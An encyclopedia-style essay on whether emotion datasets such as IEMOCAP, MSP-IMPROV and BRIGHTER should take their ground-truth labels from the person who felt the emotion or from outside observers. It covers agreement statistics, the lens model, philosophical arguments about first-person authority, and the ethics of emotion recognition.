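# Self-reported or observer-assigned emotion labels as the ground truth for affect datasets

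## What an emotion label in a dataset records

An affect dataset is a collection of recordings, pieces of writing or sensor readings, each labelled with an emotion. Researchers in affective computing, the field that builds software to recognise or respond to emotion, use these datasets to train and test models. The label may come from the person who had the emotion (a self-report label) or from somebody else who watched, listened or read (an observer label). The two often differ, and researchers disagree about which one models should learn from.

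The speech dataset *IEMOCAP* (Busso, Bulut and colleagues, 2008) contains about twelve hours of recordings of ten actors talking in pairs, cut into 10,039 turns of 4.5 seconds on average. Each turn comes with sound, video and a transcript. University students watched the scenes in order, three students to a turn, and picked emotion words for what they saw and heard. The word with the most votes became the label. Other datasets contain no speech. In *An Overview of Stress Analysis Based on Physiological Signals*, Chatzaki and Tsiknakis (2025) found 32 open datasets suitable for stress research, whose material includes brain and heart signals, skin conductance and breathing.

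Machine-learning practitioners call the labels "ground truth", meaning the answers that count as correct. During training, a model guesses an item's label, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make the dataset's label a likelier guess next time. Researchers then score the model on new items by how often it gives the dataset's label. Neither step checks the emotion in any other way. If the students misread an actress, a model that repeats their mistake scores higher on that item than one that reads her correctly. Cang, Feng and MacLean (2021) write in *What's In a Name* that whoever labels emotion data has to treat subjective, individual experiences as if they were objective quantities.

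### Felt, expressed, perceived and elicited emotion

In one improvised scene in IEMOCAP, a new mother has to leave for more than a year to serve in an army abroad. When her husband protests that it isn't fair, she answers, "I guess, you know, everybody has to make sacrifices." That sentence has at least four emotions attached to it, and they may differ.

The elicited emotion is the one the researchers chose the situation to produce, which here was sadness for both actors. A dataset can use this emotion as the label. According to Busso and colleagues, most earlier collections did something close to this by asking people to express a given emotion and labeling the recording with it.

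The perceived emotion is what other people think the speaker is feeling. The students labeled the line "neutral", according to a copy of the data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models.

The expressed emotion is what the speaker showed or meant to convey. The wife in the scene is trying to steady her husband, so the actress might say that she was conveying resignation. The felt emotion is what the actress experienced, which could have been real sadness, if she was absorbed in the part, or pleasure that the improvisation was going well. The shared copy has no column for expressed or felt emotion, so these labels are guesses. But a file could reasonably mark the same nine words as sad, neutral, resigned and pleased.

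Acting widens the gap between feeling and expression, but the gap is also common in ordinary life. In another scene on Hugging Face, an airline agent apologises to a furious customer for losing her bag, and the raters marked the apology neutral. That label is weak evidence of what the agent felt, because service workers often hide their feelings. In *Emotion Experience, Expression, and Perception*, Bagdon, Silberer and Klinger (2026) recorded feeling and expression separately for 7,200 social media posts. The people who wrote the posts labelled both the emotion an event had caused and the emotion in their post about it. Readers then tried to infer both.

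Researchers can easily compare elicited and perceived emotion because they know which emotion they set out to elicit. In *MSP-IMPROV*, Busso, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2017) had pairs of student actors improvise scenes that led to the same fixed sentence. For "How can I not?", a lazy friend in the angry scene suggests that the speaker skip class. In the happy scene, a friend asks whether the speaker will accept a job they have just landed, and in the neutral scene the question is about a shopping coupon. Across all the fixed sentences, the actors gave 165 deliveries in scenes written for anger. Most raters heard anger in 107 of these and no particular emotion in 52. If the labels came from the scenes, all 165 would be labeled angry.

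The same problem arises with sensor data. A researcher can label a whole stretch of heart signal "stress" because the person was doing a stressful task. Chatzaki and Tsiknakis point out that people do not all respond to a stressor in the same way, so a researcher cannot tell from the task alone what any one person felt.

### The lens model

Psychologists have a standard diagram of how one person's feeling leads to another person's judgement of it. Egon Brunswik drew the original to explain perception, in which the mind has no direct access to an object and must infer it from several unreliable cues. The diagram is shaped like a lens because lines spread from the object to the cues and converge again on the judgement.

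Klaus Scherer adapted Brunswik's lens model to the voice. *Path Models of Vocal Emotion Communication* (Bänziger, Hosoya and Scherer, 2015) describes the process in three steps. First, the speaker's state alters measurable features of the voice, such as pitch, loudness and tempo (the distal cues). The sound then reaches the listener, who forms impressions of it, such as roughness or unsteadiness (the proximal percepts), and finally infers an emotion from those impressions. The first step is subject to what Scherer calls "push", the effect of the internal state on the voice, and "pull", the effect of outside models of how one ought to sound. For example, a helpline worker's cheerful voice may result almost entirely from pull.

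Information can be lost at every step, partly because a cue is rarely specific to one emotion. *Emotional expression in music*, which studies the same problem in performed music, explains that fast speech fits both fear and happiness, and that a low pitch fits boredom, sadness and peacefulness.

The model also has a mathematical form. One regression predicts the speaker's emotion from the measured cues, with a multiple correlation R<sub>e</sub>. A second regression predicts the listener's judgement from the same cues, with a multiple correlation R<sub>s</sub>. A third number, G, is the correlation between the two sets of predictions; it is high when listeners weight the cues in the way that speakers actually produce them. If whatever the cues fail to explain on one side is unrelated to whatever they fail to explain on the other, the listener's accuracy is

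accuracy = R<sub>e</sub> × G × R<sub>s</sub>

If each multiple correlation is 0.8 and G is 0.9, all fairly high values, accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about 0.58.

Each kind of label describes a different stage of the lens model. An elicited label describes what the researchers did to the speaker, before the speaker produced any cues. A self-report of felt emotion describes the speaker's own state, which may not show in the voice at all. A self-report of expressed emotion also comes from the speaker, but it describes what they were trying to convey through the cues. An observer label describes what the observer perceived, after all the information lost between the speaker and the observer.

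A person who labels a video of their own behaviour can draw on memory as well as the picture and sound available to a stranger. Six of the IEMOCAP actors did this. Busso and Narayanan (2008), in *The expression and perception of emotions*, treated the actors' labels as closer than strangers' labels to what the actors had intended, on the assumption that people decode their own emotions better than strangers do. They called this an assumption and conceded that people may not be aware of their own inner state. Theorists of constructed emotion go further and doubt that the speaker has a ready-made state to report.

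### Categories and ratings

Labels for text usually come from a list of named categories. *Emotion Annotation* (Öhman, 2021) traces most lists to two psychologists, Paul Ekman, who proposed six basic emotions (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), and Robert Plutchik, who added anticipation and trust to make eight. GoEmotions, a dataset of online posts, has 27 categories. Longer lists describe feelings better, but their categories overlap and raters disagree more often.

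A label can also be a set of numbers. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant a state is, and arousal (or activation) is how calm or excited it is. Many datasets add dominance, which runs from weak to strong. IEMOCAP's raters scored these dimensions by choosing from rows of five cartoon figures, so they did not have to agree on what a word like "frustrated" means.

A category label and a numeric rating can conflict for the same item. The sentence about sacrifices is labeled "neutral" but has a valence of 2 on a scale where 3 is the middle, so the raters who gave numbers found it slightly unpleasant. Numeric scales also differ between datasets. An activation score of 5 means "excited" in IEMOCAP but "calm" on the MSP-IMPROV rating form.

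### Measuring agreement

Since nobody can look up the correct emotion, dataset builders usually check their labels by asking whether different raters give the same ones. The simplest measure is the percentage of items on which two raters agree, and it flatters them, because some agreement happens by luck. Cohen's kappa takes the luck out. With A<sub>o</sub> for the agreement observed and A<sub>e</sub> for the agreement expected by chance,

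κ = (A<sub>o</sub> − A<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − A<sub>e</sub>)

Kappa divides the agreement the raters reached beyond chance by the most they could have reached beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would give, and a negative value means less.

In *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, Artstein and Poesio (2008) give an example whose numbers apply directly to emotion labels. Suppose two raters label 100 clips as angry or neutral.

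| | Rater A: angry | Rater A: neutral | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater B: angry | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Rater B: neutral | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Raters A and B agree on 70 of 100 clips, 20 labelled "angry" and 50 "neutral", so observed agreement (A<sub>o</sub>) is 0.70. Rater A labels 30% of the clips "angry" and rater B 40%. If they chose at random in those proportions, they would agree on "angry" in 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 of cases and on "neutral" in 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42. Expected agreement (A<sub>e</sub>) is therefore 0.54, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35. This means the raters achieved about a third of the agreement possible beyond chance.

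Correcting for chance agreement lowers the score more when one label dominates, as "neutral" often does in everyday speech. If both raters use it for 95% of clips, they would agree on 90.5% by chance, so agreement of 90% is slightly worse than chance.

Kappa also depends on how the dataset builders divide emotions into categories. Across all of IEMOCAP, the raters reached 0.27 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. When Busso and colleagues merged "happy" with "excited" and pooled fear, disgust and surprise, kappa rose to 0.35 for the same recordings and raters.

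Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D<sub>o</sub> / D<sub>e</sub>

Here D<sub>o</sub> is the observed disagreement and D<sub>e</sub> the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha can be calculated for any number of raters and with missing labels, and the researcher can choose how much weight to give each kind of disagreement. With named categories, every mismatch usually counts the same, and the 100 clips above give an alpha of 0.34. With valence ratings, the usual weight is the squared difference, so a 1 against a 5 counts sixteen times as much as a 1 against a 2. Alphas under about 0.67 are commonly treated as unreliable, and Öhman reports that emotion labels seldom do well by such standards. In *A Customer Journey in the Land of Oz* (2025), a study of customer service conversations, alpha between the customers' own labels and those of outside annotators averaged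 0.21. Such a figure measures how closely the two kinds of label agree, but doesn't show which is wrong when they differ.

For continuous ratings many researchers use the concordance correlation coefficient, or CCC. An ordinary correlation ρ asks only whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together. CCC also penalises a difference in level or spread:

CCC = 2ρσ<sub>x</sub>σ<sub>y</sub> / (σ<sub>x</sub>² + σ<sub>y</sub>² + (μ<sub>x</sub> − μ<sub>y</sub>)²)

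The μ's are the two averages and the σ's are the two standard deviations. If a woman rates her valence in three clips as 1, 2 and 3, and an observer rates the same clips 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1. The CCC is only 0.25, because the observer rated each clip two points higher than she did.

### Reliability and validity

All three coefficients bear on reliability, which is how consistently a measure gives the same result under the same conditions. Validity is how well a measure captures what it is meant to capture. Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity, since raters who contradict each other cannot all be right. But reliability does not guarantee validity. They note that two observers who share a prejudice can both be "objectively wrong".

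Two self-reports of the same experience can disagree. Cang and colleagues had 20 people play an unnerving video game and then review the recording twice, once describing their feelings in words they had already placed on a scale from relaxed to stressed, and once tracing that scale with a joystick. The two accounts fell on the same side of the midpoint 68.6% of the time, and their correlation was 0.25. Some of the disagreement may come from differences between the two methods.

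The lens model gives a reason to expect observers to make the same errors. Raters hear the same cues and have learned much the same rules for reading them, so they can converge on one answer whether or not the cues carried the feeling. Bagdon and colleagues' posts show this pattern. They scored matches between labels with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many cases of an emotion a rater catches with how often the rater is right when naming it. Readers' labels scored 0.57 on average against one another's but only 0.47 against the author's own label for the post. For joy, the scores were 0.82 and 0.58. Taking the majority vote of three readers, the usual remedy for noisy labels, raised the match with the author only from 0.47 to 0.48. A vote cancels errors that raters make separately, but not errors they share. If the woman was grieving when she spoke the line about sacrifices, three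 raters who all hear "neutral" agree perfectly but are wrong about what she felt.

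## The case for labels given by the person who had the feeling

The readers in Bagdon and colleagues' study agreed with one another more than with the people who wrote the posts. Supporters of self-report labels would expect this, since the readers had only the text and the writers had also felt the emotion. The preference for self-report usually rests on some mixture of four claims: that feeling is part of what an emotion is, that people know things about their own emotions that nobody else knows, that outsiders add errors to datasets, and that people have a right to the last word on what they feel. Each could be true without the others. People could have that right even if they were often wrong about their own emotions, in which case it would be a poor reason to treat their reports as accurate data.

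### Feeling as part of the emotion

Suppose a grieving widower smiles and jokes through a dinner party, and every guest leaves thinking he was happy. Most people would say the guests were wrong, however many of them there were. According to the conceptual argument, this is because his grief consists partly of how the evening felt to him, and a guest who judges by his smile describes only his outward behavior.

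The argument works best for bodily sensations. Many philosophers hold that nobody can feel as if they are in pain without being in pain, because a sensation just is the way it feels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* (2003, revised November 2026) draws on Alvin Goldman to point out that a scientist can recognise pain in a brain scan only because earlier volunteers said when they were in pain. So the scan cannot be a fully independent check on what people say. Emotion-reading machines have the same limitation. They measure physiology, movement and sound, as *The rise of super-emotional intelligence* acknowledges, and somebody still has to say which feeling goes with which reading.

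Emotions are a harder case than pains because philosophers disagree about whether they have to be felt. Peter Goldie argued that a person can be afraid without being conscious of any fearful thoughts or feelings. Pismenny, Eickers and Prinz (2024), in *Emotional Injustice*, describe emotions as states that give events a significance, prepare people to cope with them and typically show in recognisable ways, without mentioning feeling. *Utilizing the Walla Emotion Model to Standardize Terminological Clarity* goes further. It defines an emotion as a behavioural signal and reserves the word "feeling" for the experience. By that definition, the widower's smile is his emotion and the guests read it correctly.

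Data cannot settle how to define ground truth, but a dataset builder who sets out to label felt emotion has accepted that the person's experience determines whether a label is correct. Whether the person reports that experience accurately is a separate question.

### What the person knows that others do not

Andreotta (2023), in *Partial First-Person Authority*, splits the ordinary idea that people are authorities on their own minds into two claims. The first, asymmetry, is that people know their own mental states in a way that others can't, since others have to rely on what a person says and does. The second, security, is that what people say about their own mental states is more likely to be true than what others say about those states.

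The person who had a feeling has information about it that observers lack. If the call were real, the airline agent whose apology sounded neutral to IEMOCAP's raters would know whether her jaw was clenched, how many lost bags she had already dealt with that day and whether she was hoping the customer would hang up. The raters had none of this information. According to the book *Emotional Self-Knowledge*, emotions are appraisals that people make partly with their bodies, so knowing their bodily state, such as a clenched jaw, helps them know their emotion.

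But private information improves labels only if people use it well, so the argument also needs self-reports to be secure. Philosophers have offered several accounts of what makes them secure, and Andreotta thinks the leading ones fit emotions badly.

The boldest argument for self-report is incorrigibility, which lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare define as the logical impossibility of anyone else having grounds to show that a person is mistaken about their own mental state. If that held for emotions, no observer could ever have grounds to correct a self-reported label. Few philosophers now defend a claim this strong for all mental states. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Kate, who trusts her mother but believes she doesn't, because a therapist she trusts has told her so.

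On a weaker account, introspection, a kind of inward attention, is usually accurate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, perhaps the most widely accepted view is that self-knowledge is more secure than other knowledge of the world, though not certain. Some defenders point out that errors can arise in the causal chain between a tree and the sight of it, while no such chain separates people from their own sensations. This account would be enough to support self-report labels if it held for emotions, but psychologists have documented many errors of introspection.

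The transparency method explains self-knowledge without inward attention. Gareth Evans noticed that when someone asks whether you think there will be a third world war, you consider the state of the world rather than search your mind for a belief. Alex Byrne, a philosopher at MIT, turned this into a rule: if p, believe that you believe that p. Nobody who follows it can go wrong, because anyone who accepts p already believes it. For disgust, Byrne proposes that if something is disgusting, and produces disgust reactions in you, you should believe that you feel disgust at it. Andreotta objects that this rule assumes the answer, because finding mouldy bread disgusting, in the relevant sense, already means being disgusted by it. One person can loathe broccoli and another enjoy it without either being mistaken about it, so there is no separate fact about whether it is disgusting for the rule to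 start from.

A participant asked how a film clip made them feel could easily judge the clip instead ("that was a sad scene"), and the researcher would have no way of telling.

In *Speaking My Mind*, Bar-On starts from avowals, statements of one's current state of mind such as "I'm so angry with you". Her theory, neo-expressivism, is that an avowal directly expresses the state it mentions, somewhat as a wince expresses pain, although unlike a wince it can be true or false. We don't ask people for evidence that they are in pain because their avowals aren't based on evidence. People can still be wrong, as a patient in a dentist's chair may be when she shouts "This hurts!" before the dentist has touched the tooth. Bar-On says the patient has expressed pain but not *her* pain, since there was none. She attributes such cases to causes like wishful thinking and self-deception, and denies that the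 speaker has misread anything.

Byrne, in *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On's Speaking My Mind*, objects that Bar-On's account at best explains why we presume avowals to be true. A dataset builder needs to know whether they are true. The dispute continues in *Expression and Self-Knowledge* (Bar-On and Wright, 2023), where Bar-On answers the objection that neo-expressivism doesn't adequately explain how people know their own minds, and Crispin Wright defends a pluralist alternative.

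Andreotta's own objection is that people do misread their emotions. His best case comes from the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett. Over coffee with a man, she felt her face flush and her stomach flutter and concluded that she was attracted to him, but she was coming down with flu. She had noticed her sensations correctly but drawn the wrong conclusion. Andreotta argues that if neo-expressivism were true of emotions, mistakes like this would never come from misreading the evidence, yet some seem to. He admits that the cases are not conclusive. Researchers have had trouble replicating one of the experiments he relies on, and Barrett herself holds that people construct their emotions rather than detect them.

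People still have what Andreotta calls partial authority about their own emotions. They have direct access to their sensations and beliefs, but they have to interpret these to arrive at an emotion, much as an observer interprets behaviour. He takes an example from Proust, whose narrator realises that he loves Albertine when her absence causes him anguish. A friend could have reached the same conclusion, but only the narrator could reason from the anguish itself. This advantage is real but smaller than common sense suggests. It also implies that people should report more reliably whether their stomach is tight than which of 27 emotion words applies to them.

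### Authority without accuracy

In *Beyond Accuracy*, a July 2026 conference talk, Andreotta (2026) argues that it was a mistake to explain first-person authority by reliability at all. On this account, people have that authority because they can do things with their own mental states that nobody else can do for them, such as avow and endorse them. A colleague may correctly guess that I am angry but can't endorse my anger for me. People would therefore keep their authority even if a machine guessed their emotions better than they did.

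Authority of this kind does not make a self-report a more accurate label. Andreotta says that avowals are often accurate, but only contingently, and that their accuracy isn't what makes them authoritative. Winokur (2021), in *Knowing and Expressing Ourselves*, also treats authority as a special deference that others owe us and self-knowledge as a separate topic. Similarly, doctors must respect a patient's refusal of an operation, but this doesn't make the patient's view of the diagnosis correct.

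If endorsing an emotion helped to make it the emotion it is, people's authority about their emotions would guarantee their accuracy. Some philosophers make this claim about belief, holding that taking oneself to believe something can amount to believing it. An example in Andreotta's earlier paper gives good reason to doubt it for emotions. John becomes uncivil to his coworker Max after Max is promoted, and realizes he is jealous only when his other coworkers point it out. If John's endorsement created the jealousy, his coworkers would have been mistaken in calling him jealous until he agreed with them.

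An account based on avowal also favours some self-reports over others. Someone who says "I'm furious" during a quarrel is avowing, whereas someone who watches a recording of it a month later and picks 2 on a five-point valence scale is remembering and interpreting. The second person has better background knowledge than a stranger but uses broadly similar means. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes a related proposal by Maja Spener, who distinguishes attending to an experience, being passively aware of it and recollecting it, and thinks reliability has to be judged case by case. Most of the philosophical support for self-report applies to reports made in the moment rather than recalled ones.

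### The Emotion Labeling Problem

In affective computing, the argument concerns errors in data. In a short opinion article, *The Emotion Labeling Problem in Affective Computing Research*, Montag, Xu and colleagues (2025) describe three ways a label can go wrong. A person may feel and show disgust, but the rater writes "anger". A person may feel joy but show a mixture of joy and a neutral expression, which the rater labels "joy". Or a person may feel one emotion and show a blend of it and another, and the rater picks a third. They call labelling by observers "mind-reading from faces".

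Montag and colleagues consider having raters describe behaviour, for example "wide-eyed", rather than use emotion words, but object that a model trained on such labels would learn about behaviour and nothing about emotional states. They propose instead that the person in the video, picture or voice recording should label it immediately. They concede that some people have poor introspective skills, and they ask for systematic comparisons between this and other ways of labelling, but the article reports none. They also suggest inferring feelings from people's metaphors or from the events that caused the feelings, and studying the brain mechanisms involved.

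Self-labelling would not fix all three of their errors. It would correct the disgust that a rater took for anger, assuming the person knew it was disgust. It would not help with the half-hidden joy, where the rater's label already matches the feeling. The problem there is that a nearly blank face is labelled "joy", and the person in the picture would have chosen the same label. Self-labelling could make this problem more common, because people will report feelings that left little or no trace in the recording. In terms of the lens model, a more accurate label for the speaker's feeling does not add information to the cues.

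The article's strongest point concerns people who hide what they feel. Montag and colleagues want a system that could flag someone who is sad but, for social reasons, wants to look happy. Developers can't train or test that system on observer labels, because the person is smiling to convince observers, so they need at least one label from the person who was smiling.

### The last word on one's own emotions

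Kim (2026), in *Who Gets to Say How You Feel?*, recalls a job candidate who received an automated rejection after software analysed her video interview and scored her "enthusiasm" as low. She told Kim that she had been nervous, and that in her culture restraint is a sign of respect. She had no way to contest the score. Kim calls what the candidate lacked "affective sovereignty", the right to remain the final interpreter of one's own emotions.

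Pismenny and colleagues argue that a mistaken reading of someone's emotions is also unjust when it imposes an arbitrary disadvantage on someone. People often see anger in women's neutral faces. White Americans often see aggression in Black men, and white laypeople and doctors often underestimate Black people's pain, which leads to weaker treatment for Black patients. Some men mistake a woman's refusal, or even her terror, for romantic interest. Pismenny and colleagues also cite the notorious case of Sigmund Freud's patient Dora, whom a friend of her father's seems to have sexually assaulted. Freud attributed her symptoms to jealousy and to her attraction to the man.

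This kind of injustice can become a dataset's ground truth, because a majority vote doesn't cancel a stereotype that the raters share. If they all think a particular woman's resting face looks angry, asking her would expose the error. The moral argument and the argument about accuracy support each other here, because the raters' errors are systematic and affect particular groups. Social pressure can affect self-reports too. Pismenny and colleagues also list "inarticulation", with the example of "normative alexithymia", a psychologist's term for the difficulty that men raised to suppress their feelings can have in naming them.

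*Don't go reading my emotions* (2025) adds two harms that emotion-recognising software could cause. People may become alienated from their own emotions, and a dominant group may impose its emotional norms on a marginalised group and treat that group's own norms as deviant. The job candidate's low score for restraint looks like a small example of the second harm.

Some moral objections to emotion-reading, however, do not favour self-report labels. Prégent (2026) argues that greater accuracy does not by itself justify deploying these systems and may sometimes be a reason to restrict them, because some social goods depend on people being able to choose which emotions they show. A model trained on observer labels learns, at best, to recognise emotions that other people can already see, whereas one trained successfully on self-reports of felt emotion would learn to detect emotions that people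 hide. Somebody who accepts Prégent's argument could reasonably oppose creating such a dataset or want tight limits on its use.

Kim proposes building the right into the software. The system's objective penalizes contradicting the user's self-report and manipulating the user, in addition to ordinary prediction error. When it is uncertain, the system should ask. In simulations, the rate at which it contradicted self-reports fell from 32.4% to 14.1%, and the rate at which it repeated an error after a correction fell from 36.4% to 13.2%. To achieve this, it handed roughly 70% of decisions back to the user. Kim regards that as respect, not a defect, though a product team might disagree. No human participants have yet used the system in a trial.

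### Deriving the right from the limits of measurement

Kim's case is ethical. Inoshita (2026), in *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?*, tries to derive the same norm from measurement theory in five steps, by showing that no measuring system could ever take over the person's role.

It begins with a definition. Fix an item x, such as a sentence or a clip, and fix the annotation protocol: the list of labels, the instructions, the context and the time. The meaning of the emotion is then the "meaning distribution", made up of one number for each label c:

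θ<sub>c</sub>(x) = the probability that an annotator drawn at random gives x the label c

Next, Inoshita divides the uncertainty about this distribution into two parts. One comes from having too few annotators and shrinks as more people label the item. The other is the spread of the distribution itself, which remains however many people take part. One measure of the spread is the Gini–Simpson index, 1 − Σθ<sub>c</sub>², which is the chance that two randomly drawn annotators would disagree. Small samples tend to underestimate it. If the true shares are 40% "confused", 40% "disappointed" and 20% "neutral", the index is 1 − (0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04) = 0.64, but panels of five annotators would give an average of 0.51.

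Inoshita derives from this what he calls the epistemic gap. An emotion recogniser may confidently label that item "confused", and its confidence may be well calibrated across thousands of items. But that confidence is not evidence that the system has recovered this item's distribution, in which "disappointed" is just as likely. With more than twenty labels, five annotators are too few to estimate the distribution for a single item reliably.

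The fourth step is a premise that Inoshita explicitly presents as moral. If a system cannot in principle recover a quantity, its output must not be treated as the authoritative value of that quantity. His example is a scale marked in whole grams, which nobody should use to settle a difference of less than a gram.

A machine can't have the authority to settle how an emotion is interpreted, so a person must hold it. Inoshita gives it to the person who had the emotion, because only that person has privileged access to the context, history and goals involved, and because wrong labels from outside can distort people's understanding of themselves. This authority is procedural, meaning that the person has the right to settle the interpretation but may still get it wrong.

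Inoshita answers five objections. The first is that his norm repeats existing proposals for mental privacy and cognitive liberty. He replies that those protect the mind against reading and manipulation, whereas his norm concerns who interprets the result. The second is that his moral premise assumes the conclusion, and he replies that the example of the scale supports the premise without mentioning emotion. The third is that accuracy across a population is good enough. He points out that a car that changes the music because it has classified the driver as frustrated is acting on one driver. The fourth is that if emotions are constructed, as Barrett thinks, people's own readings may be as unreliable as anyone else's. He replies that he has claimed only that people are responsible for interpreting their emotions, not that they observe them infallibly. The fifth is that he has made emotions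 unreal, which he denies because many real quantities depend on a measurement convention.

The argument is weakest between its second step and its fourth. By Inoshita's own definition, a large enough panel of annotators can recover the distribution to any desired precision. For the Gini–Simpson index, multiplying by n/(n − 1), where n is the number of annotators, removes even a small panel's bias on average. No panel can turn a split distribution into a single label, which is a good reason to distrust single labels. But "irreducible" does not mean "unrecoverable in principle", and the moral premise applies only to what is unrecoverable. Inoshita could argue instead from the number of annotators that projects can realistically afford, but then the limit is partly a matter of budget.

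The derivation gives even less support for using self-reports as data. It treats meaning as the distribution of labels that a population of annotators would give, and the person who had the emotion has no special access to that distribution. Their clenched jaw and their memory of the morning are evidence about what they felt. If meaning is instead what the speaker felt, disagreement among annotators doesn't measure it. Inoshita's recommendations fit this reading, since he asks researchers to score models against the full spread of annotators' labels, which improves observer data.

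The widower's guests would all choose "happy", so the distribution of labels would have almost no spread. Inoshita allows that a measuring system may have some limited authority when the spread is negligible, so the norm would protect the widower least on the evening when his guests were most wrong about him.

In a reply, *Affective Sovereignty and the Epistemic Gap*, Kim welcomes the argument as one reason to withhold authority from machines but warns against confusing a distribution of annotators' labels with lived emotional meaning. Kim writes that a person's standing shouldn't depend on whether some measured residue passes a threshold, so the ethical argument is still needed. That argument rests on autonomy, dignity and people's control over information about themselves. Kim acknowledges that self-reports can be wrong.

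Kim's version therefore gives no more assurance than Andreotta's that a self-report is accurate. But it does support collecting self-reports for a system that has to defer to its user. Such a system needs to predict what the user would say, so the user's own label is correct by definition, even when the user is wrong about what they felt. A researcher who wants to know what people actually felt can't assume the label is correct.

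## The case for labels given by outside observers

IEMOCAP's raters heard the airline agent's apology as neutral. They knew nothing about her day, but neither did the customer in front of her, and neither would software that processed the recording. Supporters of observer labels think this makes the raters a good source of labels. These supporters can accept that people have special authority over their own feelings and still hold that a dataset of recordings should describe what is in the recordings.

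### What a model can learn from a recording

Suppose a dataset contains 100 videos of people laughing at dinner parties. Ninety of these people are happy and ten are grieving, but nothing in the videos distinguishes the two groups. If the labels are self-reports, a model can do no better than answer "happy" every time and score 90%. Observers would label all 100 videos "happy", and a model trained on their labels can learn how laughter comes across to other people.

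A drawback is that observer labels would teach a model that the chance of grief is zero, whereas a model trained on the self-reports could learn the correct chance, one in ten. The argument also assumes that observers can read the signal. Nobody can see irritation in a graph of someone's skin conductance, so the case for observers is much stronger for speech, faces and writing than for sensor data.

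Many uses of emotion labels depend on how a person comes across to others. If a caption for deaf viewers describes a line as angry, it should match what hearing viewers hear, whatever the actor felt. In *Label Authority in Speech Emotion Recognition*, Giordano, Giacomelli and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction between an archive, which might index how a speaker performed a line, and a search or accessibility tool, which needs to predict how people will hear it.

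Observers can also label material when the people who produced it can't be asked what they felt. Researchers have labelled the emotions in the White House tapes of Richard Nixon, who can no longer be asked. Observers can label fiction too, although its characters have no feelings to report. Part of BRIGHTER, a collection of emotion datasets in 28 languages, consists of sentences from a novel by the Algerian writer Mohammed Dib.

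Finally, observers sometimes notice emotions that a person denies or overlooks, as John's coworkers did when they told him he was jealous of Max. But the coworkers knew John and knew about the promotion, whereas a rater of podcast clips typically hears a stranger for a few seconds. Such cases are a good argument for labels from friends or therapists, which large datasets seldom contain.

### Why several raters help

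A researcher can ask five observers to label the same emotion and use the spread of their answers to judge how far to trust the label. With a self-report, the researcher can only ask the same person again, because nobody else had that feeling. If raters make independent errors with variance σ², the average of n ratings has an error variance of σ²/n. For five raters who are each typically off by one point on a seven-point scale, the average would typically be off by about 0.45 points.

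Giordano and colleagues used Emozionalmente, a set of 6,902 Italian clips in which 431 speakers acted an emotion on request. Five listeners judged each clip. Individual judgements matched the requested emotion 66.4% of the time, and taking the most common answer for each clip raised that to 79.1%.

That is a large gain, but if the listeners had erred independently and spread their mistakes evenly over the other six emotions, the vote would have matched about 92% of the time. Instead, some clips misled most of the people who heard them. The vote correctly identified only 67% of the clips acted as fear, and listeners often confused fear with sadness. In Bagdon and colleagues' study of social media posts, taking a vote hardly helped.

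These shared mistakes are a permanent fault if the label is supposed to describe the speaker's feeling, but they are not mistakes if it is supposed to describe what listeners perceive. Observer labels are therefore most defensible as descriptions of listeners' perceptions, with no claim about what the speaker felt.

### Perceived emotion as the stated target

In *Ethics Sheet for Automatic Emotion Recognition and Sentiment Analysis* (2021), the computational linguist Saif Mohammad points out that "emotion recognition" can mean inferring felt, expressed or perceived emotion, and that people labeling a text they did not write usually record perceived emotion. Mohammad concludes that these systems "should not claim to determine one's emotional state" from words, faces or gait. At best, they capture what someone is trying to convey or what others perceive.

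He does not prefer observers in every case. He calls people "the best judges of their emotions and of the emotions they perceive", which implies that researchers should choose the labeller to suit the question. He also warns that a majority vote usually records the perceptions of the majority group, and recommends releasing the individual ratings.

Mohammad helped create BRIGHTER, a dataset that applies his distinction. In *BRIGHTER*, Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) define their target as "what emotion most people think the speaker might have felt" given a short text. They state that they are not labeling the speaker's true emotion, which nobody could know for certain from a snippet.

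Fluent speakers labelled the data in each language. The team hired them through two crowdsourcing sites, Amazon Mechanical Turk for English and Toloka for Russian, Ukrainian and Tatar. Many of the other languages have few speakers on such sites, so the team recruited those raters directly. The number of raters varied widely.

| Raters per text | Languages (total number of raters, where known) |
|---|---|
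| 2 | Tatar (3) |
| 3 | Afrikaans, Emakhuwa (3), Igbo (3), Indonesian (16), isiXhosa (3), isiZulu (3), Javanese (13), Kinyarwanda (3), Moroccan Arabic (3), Mozambican Portuguese (3), Nigerian Pidgin (3), Sundanese (16), Swahili (3), Swedish (3), Yoruba (3) |
| 4 or 5 | Brazilian Portuguese (5), Chinese (7), Hausa (5), Hindi (5), Latin American Spanish (12), Marathi (4), Ukrainian (106) |
| 7 | German (10) |
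| Varies between 3 and 30 | Algerian Arabic (10), English (122), Romanian (8), Russian (10) |

Raters chose every emotion that applied from anger, sadness, fear, disgust, joy and surprise, or marked the text neutral. They scored each emotion from 0 (absent) to 3 (strong). Under the guidelines, a bare fact could indicate an emotion, as in "An earthquake today killed hundreds of people in my home town." After a pilot, the team added advice for particular languages, such as a note for Algerian Arabic that bitterness or jealousy might involve both anger and sadness.

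An emotion counts as present if at least two raters gave it a score above 0 and the average score is above 0.5. If five raters score a text for anger as 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the average is 0.6 and the text is labelled "anger", although three of the five saw none. The rule therefore does not quite match the definition, which refers to what "most people" think. In eleven of the languages, the same three raters scored every text, and their judgement is taken as that of most people.

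To test reliability, the team split each text's ratings into random halves, derived a label from each half, and counted how often the two labels matched, repeating this 1,000 times. Muhammad, Ousidhoum and colleagues (2025) report in *SemEval-2025 Task 11* that the scores ranged from 60% to more than 90%. Their paper describes a public competition that used BRIGHTER and data in four more languages, and drew over 700 participants. Entrants had to predict the emotions people would attribute to the speaker, so the labels and the scoring measured the same thing.

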